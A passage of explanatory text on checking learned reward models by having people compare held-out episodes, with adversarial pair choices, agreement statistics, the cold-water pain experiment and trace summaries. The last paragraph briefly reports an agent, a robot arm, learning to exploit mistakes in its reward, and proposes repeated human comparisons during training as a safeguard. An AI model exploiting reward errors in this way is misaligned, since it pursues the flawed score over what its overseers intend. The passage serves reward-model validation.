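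The most direct way to check a reward model is to test it on whole episodes that weren't used to fit it. People watch two episodes and say which is better, and the researcher counts how often the one they choose also has the higher computed return. Some pairs should be chosen to expose a faulty reward, such as a long, mediocre episode against a short, good one, two episodes with the same events in a different order, or two that differ only in the last second. With 100 pairs, an agreement of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. People also disagree with one another, and a reward can't be expected to match them more often than they match each other.

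A mismatch doesn't always mean the reward is wrong. In the cold-water experiment, most students chose to repeat the trial that contained more pain, although the other trial would have scored better on a sum of their ratings. The researcher has to decide whether the agent should improve the experience itself or people's later opinion of it. An agent that learned from later opinions might add half a minute of milder pain to a medical procedure.

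It also helps to summarise a trace in more than one way. Booth and Narayanan reduced each of their film traces to its minimum, maximum, mean, median and sum. On all five measures, the corrected traces matched the review service's ratings better than the plain averages did. This suggests that the problem was in the averaged traces and not just in the choice of summary.

These checks cover only behaviour that exists before training, and an agent may later learn to exploit mistakes in the reward, as Cabi and colleagues' robot arm did. It is therefore worth repeating the comparisons during training with the agent's highest-scoring episodes, and stopping training if people no longer choose those episodes over lower-scoring ones.
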